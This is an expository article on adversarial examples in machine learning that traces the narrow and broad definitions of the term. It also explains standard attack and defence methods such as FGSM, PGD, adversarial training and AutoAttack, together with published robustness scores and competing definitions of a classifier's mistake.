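# Adversarial examples: the narrow definition, the broad definition, and how they differ

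## Where the term comes from and what is needed to follow it

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that an image-recognition model labeled correctly. They changed the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the model then labeled it a gibbon with high confidence.

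Researchers use the term in two senses. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a correctly classified input plus a small or minimal perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. In the broad sense, it is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The perturbed panda image fits both definitions, while an image that an attacker creates from scratch to confuse a model fits only the broad one.

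### Classifiers, training sets and test error

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a list of pixel brightness values. Much of the early research used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), so a classifier for MNIST turns 784 numbers into one of ten labels. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. A spam filter has only two labels, so it can use a single score and a threshold.

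A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the adjustable numbers in the scoring rule, which are called its parameters. The procedure uses a training set, a collection of inputs with their true labels. The true label is the right answer for an input, though in practice researchers usually go by what human labelers say. A neural network is a classifier of this sort that passes its input through several layers of simple arithmetic, each with its own parameters. A linear classifier just multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results.

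A classifier can do well on its training set by memorizing it, so developers hold back a separate test set and measure the share of it that the classifier gets wrong, called the test error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained one small network on MNIST that made no mistakes on the training set and had a test error of 1.64%. One of their linear classifiers got 6.7% of the training set wrong and had a test error of 7.4%.

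A test error of 1.64% is a fair estimate of the error rate on future images if those images come from the same probability distribution as the test examples. The estimate also relies on the assumption that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains this as meaning that all training and test examples come from one distribution, and that knowing one example gives no information about the others. The test error is an average over typical inputs, so it gives almost no information about an input that the distribution would hardly ever produce.

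*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that an attacker breaks both halves of the assumption. The inputs are no longer identically distributed, because the attacker can choose strange ones, such as a doctored stop sign. They are no longer independent, because the attacker can find one input that the classifier gets wrong and send it every time. Against such an attacker, a classifier with a test error of 1.64% can be wrong on every input it receives.

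### The decision boundary, the loss and the gradient

Each input can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input, so an MNIST digit is a point in 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions with different labels, where the two highest scores tie. For a two-label classifier with a single score, such as a malware detector, it is the set of points where the score equals the threshold. A change to an input alters the label if it moves the point across the boundary, so one can ask how far away the boundary is and in which direction.

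Finding that direction takes two more ideas. The first is the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier did on one example. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The loss is a better guide for this than a count of errors because it changes smoothly with the parameters, while the count stays the same under most small adjustments and then jumps.

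The second is the gradient, a list that gives, for each number that could change, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them in the opposite direction to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the gradient of the loss at that point is (2, −1, 0, 0.5). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 then adds about 0.02 to the loss, and lowering the second by 0.01 adds about 0.01. Changing the third slightly has almost no effect. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the same method with a picture of an airplane. The attacker tests which direction of change raises the probability of "cat" and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

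### Three ways to measure a change

The narrow definition speaks of a small perturbation, and "small" needs a measure. The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original, the attacker's starting point. A norm turns that list of differences into one number. Three norms do most of the work in this literature:

- L0 counts how many entries changed at all. (Strictly, it fails one of the conditions that mathematicians put on a norm, but everybody uses the word.)
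- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: square the changes, add them up, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single entry.

Two different perturbations of the four-pixel image show how the measures come apart.

| Change to each pixel | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, +0.3, −0.4, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.25, −0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two perturbations are the same size in L2, since 0.09 + 0.16 and 4 × 0.0625 both equal 0.25, which has a square root of 0.5. The first is smaller in L0, and the second is smaller in L-infinity. Researchers usually fix a budget, written epsilon, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use in a stated norm. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows the second perturbation but not the first, and an L0 budget of 2 does the reverse, so a budget is only meaningful when its norm is given.

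None of the three distance measures reliably tracks meaning. Goodfellow's 2018 article compares distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest two digits with different labels are a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart in L2. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 in L2, but people can still recognize it as a 4. L2 therefore puts the noisy 4 further from the clean 4 than the 9 is. L-infinity orders this case correctly, with a distance of 0.3 for the noise and 1.0 for the change of digit.

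### From spam filters to the name

People were trying to fool classifiers long before the term "adversarial example" existed. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied spammers who got past filters by adding innocent words to their e-mails and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. The filters were naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word for or against an e-mail being spam. To get through, a spammer has to change enough words to bring the total below a threshold, but each change has a cost, because a mangled advertisement sells less. The paper works out the lowest-cost set of changes that gets an e-mail through and calls the result the "minimum cost camouflage". This is the e-mail nearest to the original, measured in cost, that the filter lets through, and it anticipates the narrow definition by nine years.

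In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the spammer knows everything about the filter. Their attacker can only submit messages and see whether they pass. The attacker starts from an ideal e-mail, the one with the best sales pitch, and wants the closest version that passes. In the simplest case, closeness is measured by the number of words added or removed, which is the L0 distance. For linear filters that only check whether each word is present, Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm that uses a manageable number of queries to find a passing e-mail at most twice as far from the ideal as the closest one.

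All of this concerned linear classifiers, and for a while nonlinear ones looked safer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recount how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and got past it with only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried. Šrndić and Laskov guessed that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. Battista Biggio's group at the University of Cagliari suspected that the attack was wrong for a nonlinear target and that one based on the gradient would work.

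In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues followed the gradient of the classifier's score, within a maximum distance from the starting point, to evade both neural networks and support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. They tested the method on handwritten digits and malicious PDFs. They used the vocabulary of computer security, such as "evasion" and "attack samples". They wanted the malicious file to pass with high confidence, because moving the threshold a little easily stops an attack that only just crosses the boundary.

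Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar method in the same year while pursuing a different goal. By Biggio and Roli's account, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks (neural networks with many layers) had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were nearly invisible. They found such a change for every network and image they tried. In one set of pictures, the changes caused a range of objects that had been labeled correctly to be labeled as ostriches.

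Their measurements on MNIST show that a network with low test error can still be vulnerable to small distortions. One network had a test error of 1.64%, but an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. That average is a root mean square over 784 pixels, so it corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6, well below the 2.83 between Goodfellow's neighboring 4 and 9.

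Szegedy and colleagues called these perturbed images "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, a co-author, later wrote that he had coined the term while helping with the paper. He also wrote that Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013, that Szegedy's appeared at the end of that year, and that his oldest written record of Szegedy's result was an e-mail from 2012. Biggio and Roli object to any history that starts with deep networks, because researchers had already been working in the field for a decade by then. Goodfellow suggests that the wider community took notice only at that point because, until about 2013, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary test data that an engineered mistake was unremarkable.

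The term was thus first used with the narrow meaning. Goodfellow and colleagues kept that meaning in 2014, when they wrote of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to examples from the dataset. In February 2017, the OpenAI post by Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four others defined adversarial examples more broadly, as any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This definition no longer required the change to be small or the input to be made from an existing example.

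Later that year Biggio and Roli listed as one of the field's misconceptions the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. In a 2018 survey, Serban and colleagues treated "evasion attack" and "adversarial example" as equivalent, but gave the smallest-change version as the formal definition because most recent work had adopted it. In June 2018 Goodfellow wrote that the community had not accepted a standard definition of the term and that its usage had evolved. He preferred the 2017 wording, partly because an attacker does not have to start with a clean image.

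### Both definitions are still in use

Authors who need a formula still usually use the narrow definition. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, defines an adversarial example as a point within a radius epsilon of an input, in a chosen norm, that the classifier labels incorrectly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the same two conditions, a wrong label and a perturbation within a size limit. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) calls the small-perturbation version the "most intuitive and widely accepted" one.

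Some later definitions also follow the 2017 wording, mostly in work on security. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) defines adversarial examples as malicious inputs deliberately designed to deceive a model, and treats small modifications as typical but not required. Some texts use both senses. *SDM* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness, first describes adversarial examples as any inputs that can mislead a model, and a few lines later gives a formula with a norm and a budget.

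Researchers occasionally extend the term further. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to inputs that differ greatly from the original but still get the same answer from the model. The narrow definition excludes these inputs because the perturbation is large, while the broad definition includes them whenever that answer is wrong for the new input.

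## The narrow definition: the smallest change that causes a misclassification

The narrow definition has two formal versions. In the first, an adversarial example is the misclassified input closest to the original input, however far away that is. The second sets a maximum distance in advance, and every misclassified input within that distance counts. The first gives more information about a model, but the second is much easier to test, and nearly all published scores use it.

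### The closest misclassified input, or any within a budget

Szegedy and colleagues stated the first version as an optimization problem. Take an image x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and choose a label l that the classifier f does not give to x. The problem is then:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here r is the perturbation and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 norm. The solution x + r is the nearest valid image that the classifier labels l. Solving the problem for each wrong label and keeping the shortest r gives the nearest misclassified image.

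An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues combined the two aims into one sum, c times the size of r plus the loss for label l, which an ordinary optimization routine can lower step by step. If the constant c is too high, the perturbation is too small to change the label, and if c is too low, the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. They searched for the value of c that gave the smallest successful perturbation. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is the global one), but a neural network's loss is not, so the perturbations they found may be larger than the true minimum. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restated the same problem and introduced stronger attacks of this kind for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms.

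Croce and Hein (2020) define the second version in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a model correctly labels an input x as c, then a point z is an adversarial example for x when the model gives z a label other than c, the distance from x to z is at most the budget epsilon, and z is a valid input. Goodfellow and colleagues had taken this approach in 2014, using the L-infinity norm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use a more general definition, in which each input has a set S of allowed perturbations that should capture the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person. They also used an L-infinity budget and left better notions of similarity to future research.

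The two versions give different results for a single input. Practically every input has a nearest misclassified point, so under the first version only the distance to that point matters. Under the second, an input can have no adversarial examples or infinitely many. The model's confidence in the wrong label also tends to differ. The nearest misclassified point lies just across the decision boundary, so the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the correct one. An attacker with a fixed budget has no reason to stop there and can use all of it to maximize the loss, which produces confident mistakes.

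In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, a study of a model that rates medical scans, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) give both the smallest-change definition and one that limits the size of the change. They explain that people often use a limit because the exact minimum is difficult to find in a modern network.

### From distances to robust accuracy

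The distance of each test input, meaning the size of its smallest successful perturbation, determines the model's robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose a test set has five images. The model already gets one wrong, so its distance is 0. The other four have distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. An image counts toward robust accuracy if its distance is larger than the budget. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of zero (the ordinary test accuracy, usually called clean accuracy), 60% at 0.015, 40% at 0.03, 20% at 0.1, and 0% from 0.12 upward. A test with a fixed budget measures one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget.

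The average distance is a poor substitute for the curve because it doesn't show which model is more robust at a given budget. If one model has a distance of 0.03 on every input, and another has 0.01 on half of them and 0.05 on the rest, both average 0.03. At a budget of 0.02, the first model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At 0.04, the first has 0% and the second still has 50%. Szegedy and colleagues reported only averages, but these still showed that a less accurate model can be more robust. A linear classifier with heavy regularization (a penalty on large weights) got 20% of the MNIST test digits wrong, but it took an average distortion of 0.14 per pixel to bring its accuracy to zero. A neural network that got only 1.64% wrong reached zero at less than half that distortion.

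Robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. A mid-sized network trained to resist attacks had robust accuracies of 47%, 33%, 22% and 11% at L-infinity budgets of 8/255, 12/255, 16/255 and 32/255. (Image files store brightness in steps of 1/255.) Each figure probably comes from a version of the network trained for that budget, so the four don't show how a single trained model's accuracy changes with the budget.

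### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin their explanation of why the distances are so short with a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier takes the 10,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 grayscale image and gives each one a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. For one photograph of a cat, the total is 1.

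Now suppose we lower every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1, to zero. With changes just over 0.01, the answer becomes "dog". On a scale of 255 brightness levels, 0.01 is about two and a half levels. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out.

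In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, a perturbation of epsilon per input can move the score by epsilon × m × n. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation does not grow with n, but its effect on the score does. If the score is still 1 and the weights are still 0.01, a 200 × 200 image needs a change of just over 0.0025 per pixel, which is less than one brightness level. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should not respond to differences that small, because an image file with 8 bits per pixel discards them. They compare the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the hiding of a message inside a picture), because the linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

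The same perturbation has a different size under other norms. Its L2 norm is the square root of 10,000 × 0.0001, which is 1. An attacker with an L0 budget could change only a few pixels, but could change them completely. Switching one pixel between black and white shifts the score by at most 0.01, so this attacker needs to change more than 100 pixels.

Besides high dimension, the argument requires that typical inputs line up only weakly with the weights. The example works because a score of 1 is small next to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 100. If half the weights are positive, an image could score as high as 50. An image with a score of 40 would need a change of 0.4 per pixel, which anybody would notice.

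### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network isn't linear, and before 2014 people suspected that its extreme nonlinearity was to blame for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so a perturbation that would fool a linear model should fool a network as well. This led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which has four steps:

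1. Compute the loss on the original input with its true label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by epsilon and add the result to the input, keeping every value within the valid range.

The perturbation is epsilon × sign(gradient). For the earlier four-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), with gradient (2, −1, 0, 0.5) and a budget of 0.05, the perturbed image is (0.25, 0.45, 0.5, 0.95). The predicted rise in loss, based on the gradient, is 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.175. Moving each pixel in proportion to its gradient, with 0.05 for the first, gives a predicted rise of only about 0.13. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel less does not let another move more. Each pixel with a nonzero gradient should therefore move as far as the budget allows.

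For a linear two-class model, the method finds the most damaging perturbation within a given budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, the same budget gave a neural network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits at this budget, since nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink.

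Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM, which needs so little computation, as evidence for their explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the loss only has to keep rising between the image and its altered version for the attack to succeed, and it need not rise in a straight line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces, each covering one region of the input space. If the explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them was more nonlinear than a path in a random direction.

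A theorem from February 2026 supports a version of the linear argument for untrained networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks with random weights and two possible answers. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across a whole image. The paper proves that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. If most of the input's d values are not close to zero, the step has an L2 length on the order of the input's own length divided by √d. This is essentially the shortest length that works, because even a single random linear classifier needs a perturbation of that order.

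The proof uses three bounds that hold with high probability: the output at the starting point is at most some constant a in size, the gradient there has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. The same argument works uphill for a negative output. The third bound means that the network is close to linear within that distance, as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed.

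The linear example has the same scale. A 10,000-pixel image of uniform mid-gray has an L2 length of 50, and 50 divided by √10,000 is 0.5. The perturbation that changed the cat's classification had a length of 1.

The theorem covers only networks of constant depth whose layers do not widen too much, and it requires a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step between layers), which excludes the popular ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it also holds for ReLU. Because a random network has not learned correct answers, they prove only that its answer changes, not that it becomes wrong. Training could in principle move the boundary further from the inputs, and adversarial training does so to some extent.

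### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

FGSM computes one gradient at the starting point and relies on it for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient at each one. (For an attacker it is really ascent, since the loss goes up.) Each step has the form

new x = project(x + α × sign(gradient at x)),

where α is the step size. "Project" means moving the point back to the nearest one within the budget. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.05, a pixel that started at 0.2 may not go above 0.25. If a step takes it to 0.2625, projection puts it back at 0.25. A pixel can also turn around halfway, when the gradient at the new point has the opposite sign. FGSM has no way of doing that.

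*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses typical attack settings on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The attack runs three times per image, and the image counts as broken if any run causes a mistake. Each run starts from a random point within the budget and takes 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The steps add up to five times the budget, so a run can reach the limit and still have steps left to change direction.

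Random starts matter because the loss has many local peaks, and a single run could get stuck on a low one. To check how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. The team conjectured from this that no attack that relies on gradients alone would find much higher peaks than PGD does, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out an isolated higher one.

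They used the attack for training as well. Their objective is to choose the parameters that minimize the average, over the data, of the highest loss within the allowed set of perturbations:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the parameters, δ the perturbation, y the true label and L the loss. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. In practice, training replaces each image with its attacked version before updating the parameters. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

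Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which lowered its error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. One-step training takes much less computing, but it can fail badly at larger budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement*, networks trained with a one-step method on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture, in 100 classes) scored 22.7% at 8/255, close to the 23.8% for networks trained with ten-step PGD. At 32/255 the one-step networks scored 0.00% and the PGD networks 4.1%.

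### Why a reported robust accuracy is an upper bound

An attack that changes a model's label for an image proves that an adversarial example exists by producing one, but an attack that fails may have missed one. If PGD breaks 40 images out of 100, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Likewise, the distance an attack finds is never shorter than the smallest distance that causes a misclassification.

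Balli and colleagues report an example but don't comment on it. Their one-step attack changed the scan model's rating in up to 75% of cases at intermediate budgets. A much more elaborate attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change and has no fixed budget, succeeded in only about half. An attack without a size limit should almost always succeed, so the failures probably come from the search rather than from the model's robustness.

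Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness results to two features of PGD. One is the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and has no single value that suits every case. The other is the usual logarithmic loss, whose gradient can vanish. For example, if a model has two labels and the true one scores 2 higher than the other, the true label's probability is 0.88 and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the model's answers, but the probability becomes 1 to within the computer's precision. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. When they divided its scores by a constant, which left its answers unchanged, the same attack measured its robustness much more accurately.

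AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between the model's scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's scores from up to 5,000 queries instead of gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

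Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, adopted it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool.

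Nobody knows exactly how far a model's true robust accuracy lies below the AutoAttack figure, but the gap seems to be small for models made by adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attacked the top RobustBench models with BETA, a method derived differently, and got almost the same results as AutoAttack. We can be less confident about unusual defenses. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard gives two numbers for each model, the AutoAttack result and the best known one, because a custom attack sometimes does better.

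### The best scores so far

Most work on CIFAR-10 uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. In 2023 the best score on RobustBench at this budget was 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by working out how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Their best model trained on 300 million images generated to resemble those in CIFAR-10, which has 60,000.

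*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then reached 75.28% without further training by adding a filter before each activation function in the leading model. When an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average, so an attacker gains nothing from small changes around it. The filter also passes back no gradient for those values. Similar gaps in the gradient have misled PGD before, so part of the 1.6-point gain could come from that. This is less of a worry because Square Attack doesn't need gradients.

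Wu, Song and colleagues came close in 2025 with a different type of network, which reached 74.97% (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Bunzel (2026) still names the model by Amini and colleagues as the most robust on CIFAR-10 in *VanillaBench*, a survey of the leaderboard from July 2026.

ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has a smaller standard budget of 4/255. Amini and colleagues also raised the leaderboard record there, from 59.56% to 62.12%.

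Bartoldson and colleagues expect progress on CIFAR-10 to slow down. They fitted formulas to the results of many training runs, and in these formulas accuracy on attacked images levels off at around 90% however much computing power is used. People also scored about 90% in the paper's small human study, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label. Matching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

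### What robustness costs on ordinary images

In an early experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On harder datasets, it reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Papers on robustness rarely state the size of this loss, because they report the robust model's clean accuracy without an ordinary model's for comparison.

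Bunzel calculated the gap for 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table lists these gaps beside the records of Amini and colleagues. Each gap is an average over all robust models in a category, in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Record robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
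| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairer estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the gaps in the third column also reflect the better architectures or extra training data that the best ordinary models often have. About half of the architecture matches are only approximate. With exact matches alone, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

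The averages also include many old models. The model with the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The model by Wu and colleagues has 0.3 points less robust accuracy but labels 95.76% of clean images correctly, which probably makes it the better choice for most uses. A hybrid of a robust classifier and an ordinary one has the smallest gap in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list for this budget, at 4.3 points.

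The loss in ordinary performance also depends on the task. When Balli and colleagues generated attacks while training their scan model, the success rate of the elaborate attack on the model's ratings fell from about 50% to 7%, and they measured no loss in ordinary performance. Their images showed plastic test objects with at most one cylinder to find, a much simpler task than sorting photographs into a thousand categories.

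## What counts as a mistake

RobustBench measures robust accuracy by attacking test images and comparing the model's answers on the changed images with the labels of the originals. This comparison is fair as long as the change doesn't alter the correct answer. Small perturbations of photographs usually don't alter it, but no norm guarantees this. Researchers who define a mistake differently can report different scores for the same model, and can even prove theorems that seem to contradict each other.

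### Three tests of the same answer

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the model's new answer with. Write x for the original input, x′ for a changed input within the budget, h for the model and c for the function that gives the true label. An attack succeeds

- under the prediction-change test if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the model's answer differs from its own earlier answer;
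- under the corrupted-instance test if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the original's true label;
- under the error-region test if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer differs from the changed input's own true label.

Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change test, since they searched for perturbations that made the model give a different label than it had before. Mądry and colleagues used the corrupted-instance test, since their loss always compares the model's output with the original label. The three tests can disagree about an altered image of a handwritten 3.

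| Digit before | Model's label before | Digit after | Model's label after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | no mistake | mistake | mistake |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | mistake | no mistake | no mistake |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | mistake | mistake | no mistake |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | no mistake | no mistake | mistake |

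The tests agree under two assumptions. The first is initial correctness, h(x) = c(x), which removes the two rows where the model initially predicts 8. The second, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", is that every x′ within the budget has the same true label as x. This removes the two rows where the 3 turns into a 5. The prediction-change test needs both assumptions to match the error-region test, while the corrupted-instance test needs only truth proximity. The narrow definition includes initial correctness because it starts from a correctly classified input, but it does not ensure truth proximity.

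The corrupted-instance test can make sense even when truth proximity fails. Suppose a customer writes a 3 on a check and a smudge makes it look like an 8. The bank wants to know what the customer wrote, so the original's label is the right one to recover. The test is also easier to apply because that label is already in the dataset, while the error-region test requires someone to look at the altered image and label it. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other two tests can serve as approximations when nobody knows the true label c(x′), but they argue for keeping the definition of a mistake separate from the way one estimates it.

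The approximation can be badly off. Suppose a form has 20 boxes, each ticked or left blank at random, and an attacker wants to change as few boxes as possible. The true rule accepts a form if boxes 1 and 2 are both ticked, but the model has learned to accept a form only if all 20 are ticked. Under the prediction-change test, the model looks very robust, because about half the boxes are blank and the attacker has to tick 10 on average to change its answer. Under the corrupted-instance test, the average is 7.75 boxes, because the model is already wrong on a quarter of the forms and those need no changes. Under the error-region test, the average is only one box, because once boxes 1 and 2 are ticked, the model will almost certainly reject a form that it should accept.

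Diochnos and colleagues prove the general version for rules of this kind, called monotone conjunctions. Under the prediction-change test, the average distance is half the number of conditions in the model's rule, plus a negligible term. Under the error-region test, unless the model is perfect, the average distance is at most one plus the number of conditions in the shorter of the model's rule and the true rule. The standard textbook algorithm FIND-S produces overly strict models like this one for many true rules, so ordinary training can also produce this gap.

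### A perfect classifier with a robust accuracy of zero

If a model's answers match the true labels everywhere, no attack can succeed under the error-region test, but the model can still fail under the other two. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example with parity functions. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is even or odd.

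Suppose all four positions of a four-bit input count toward the parity. The input 0110 has two ones, so its label is "even". An attacker who may change one bit turns it into 1110, which has three ones. The perfect classifier correctly labels this "odd". Under the corrupted-instance test this is a mistake, because the original input's label is "even". The same happens with every input, because flipping any bit changes the parity. The risk, meaning the share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds, is therefore 1 under the corrupted-instance test. Under the error-region test it is 0, however many bits the attacker may change.

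Parity is an unusual task, since almost nothing in the real world changes class with every small edit. But a milder form of the problem appears wherever two classes come close to each other. Gourdeau and colleagues also point out that once the budget covers the whole input space, only a classifier that gives the same answer to everything can pass the corrupted-instance test. Under the error-region test, the true function is still the best classifier at any budget.

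Neither risk is always larger. If the true boundary runs through the neighborhood of an input but the model gives the same answer throughout that neighborhood, the corrupted-instance risk can be zero while the error-region risk is positive, as in the last row of the digit table.

### What a model can learn depends on the test

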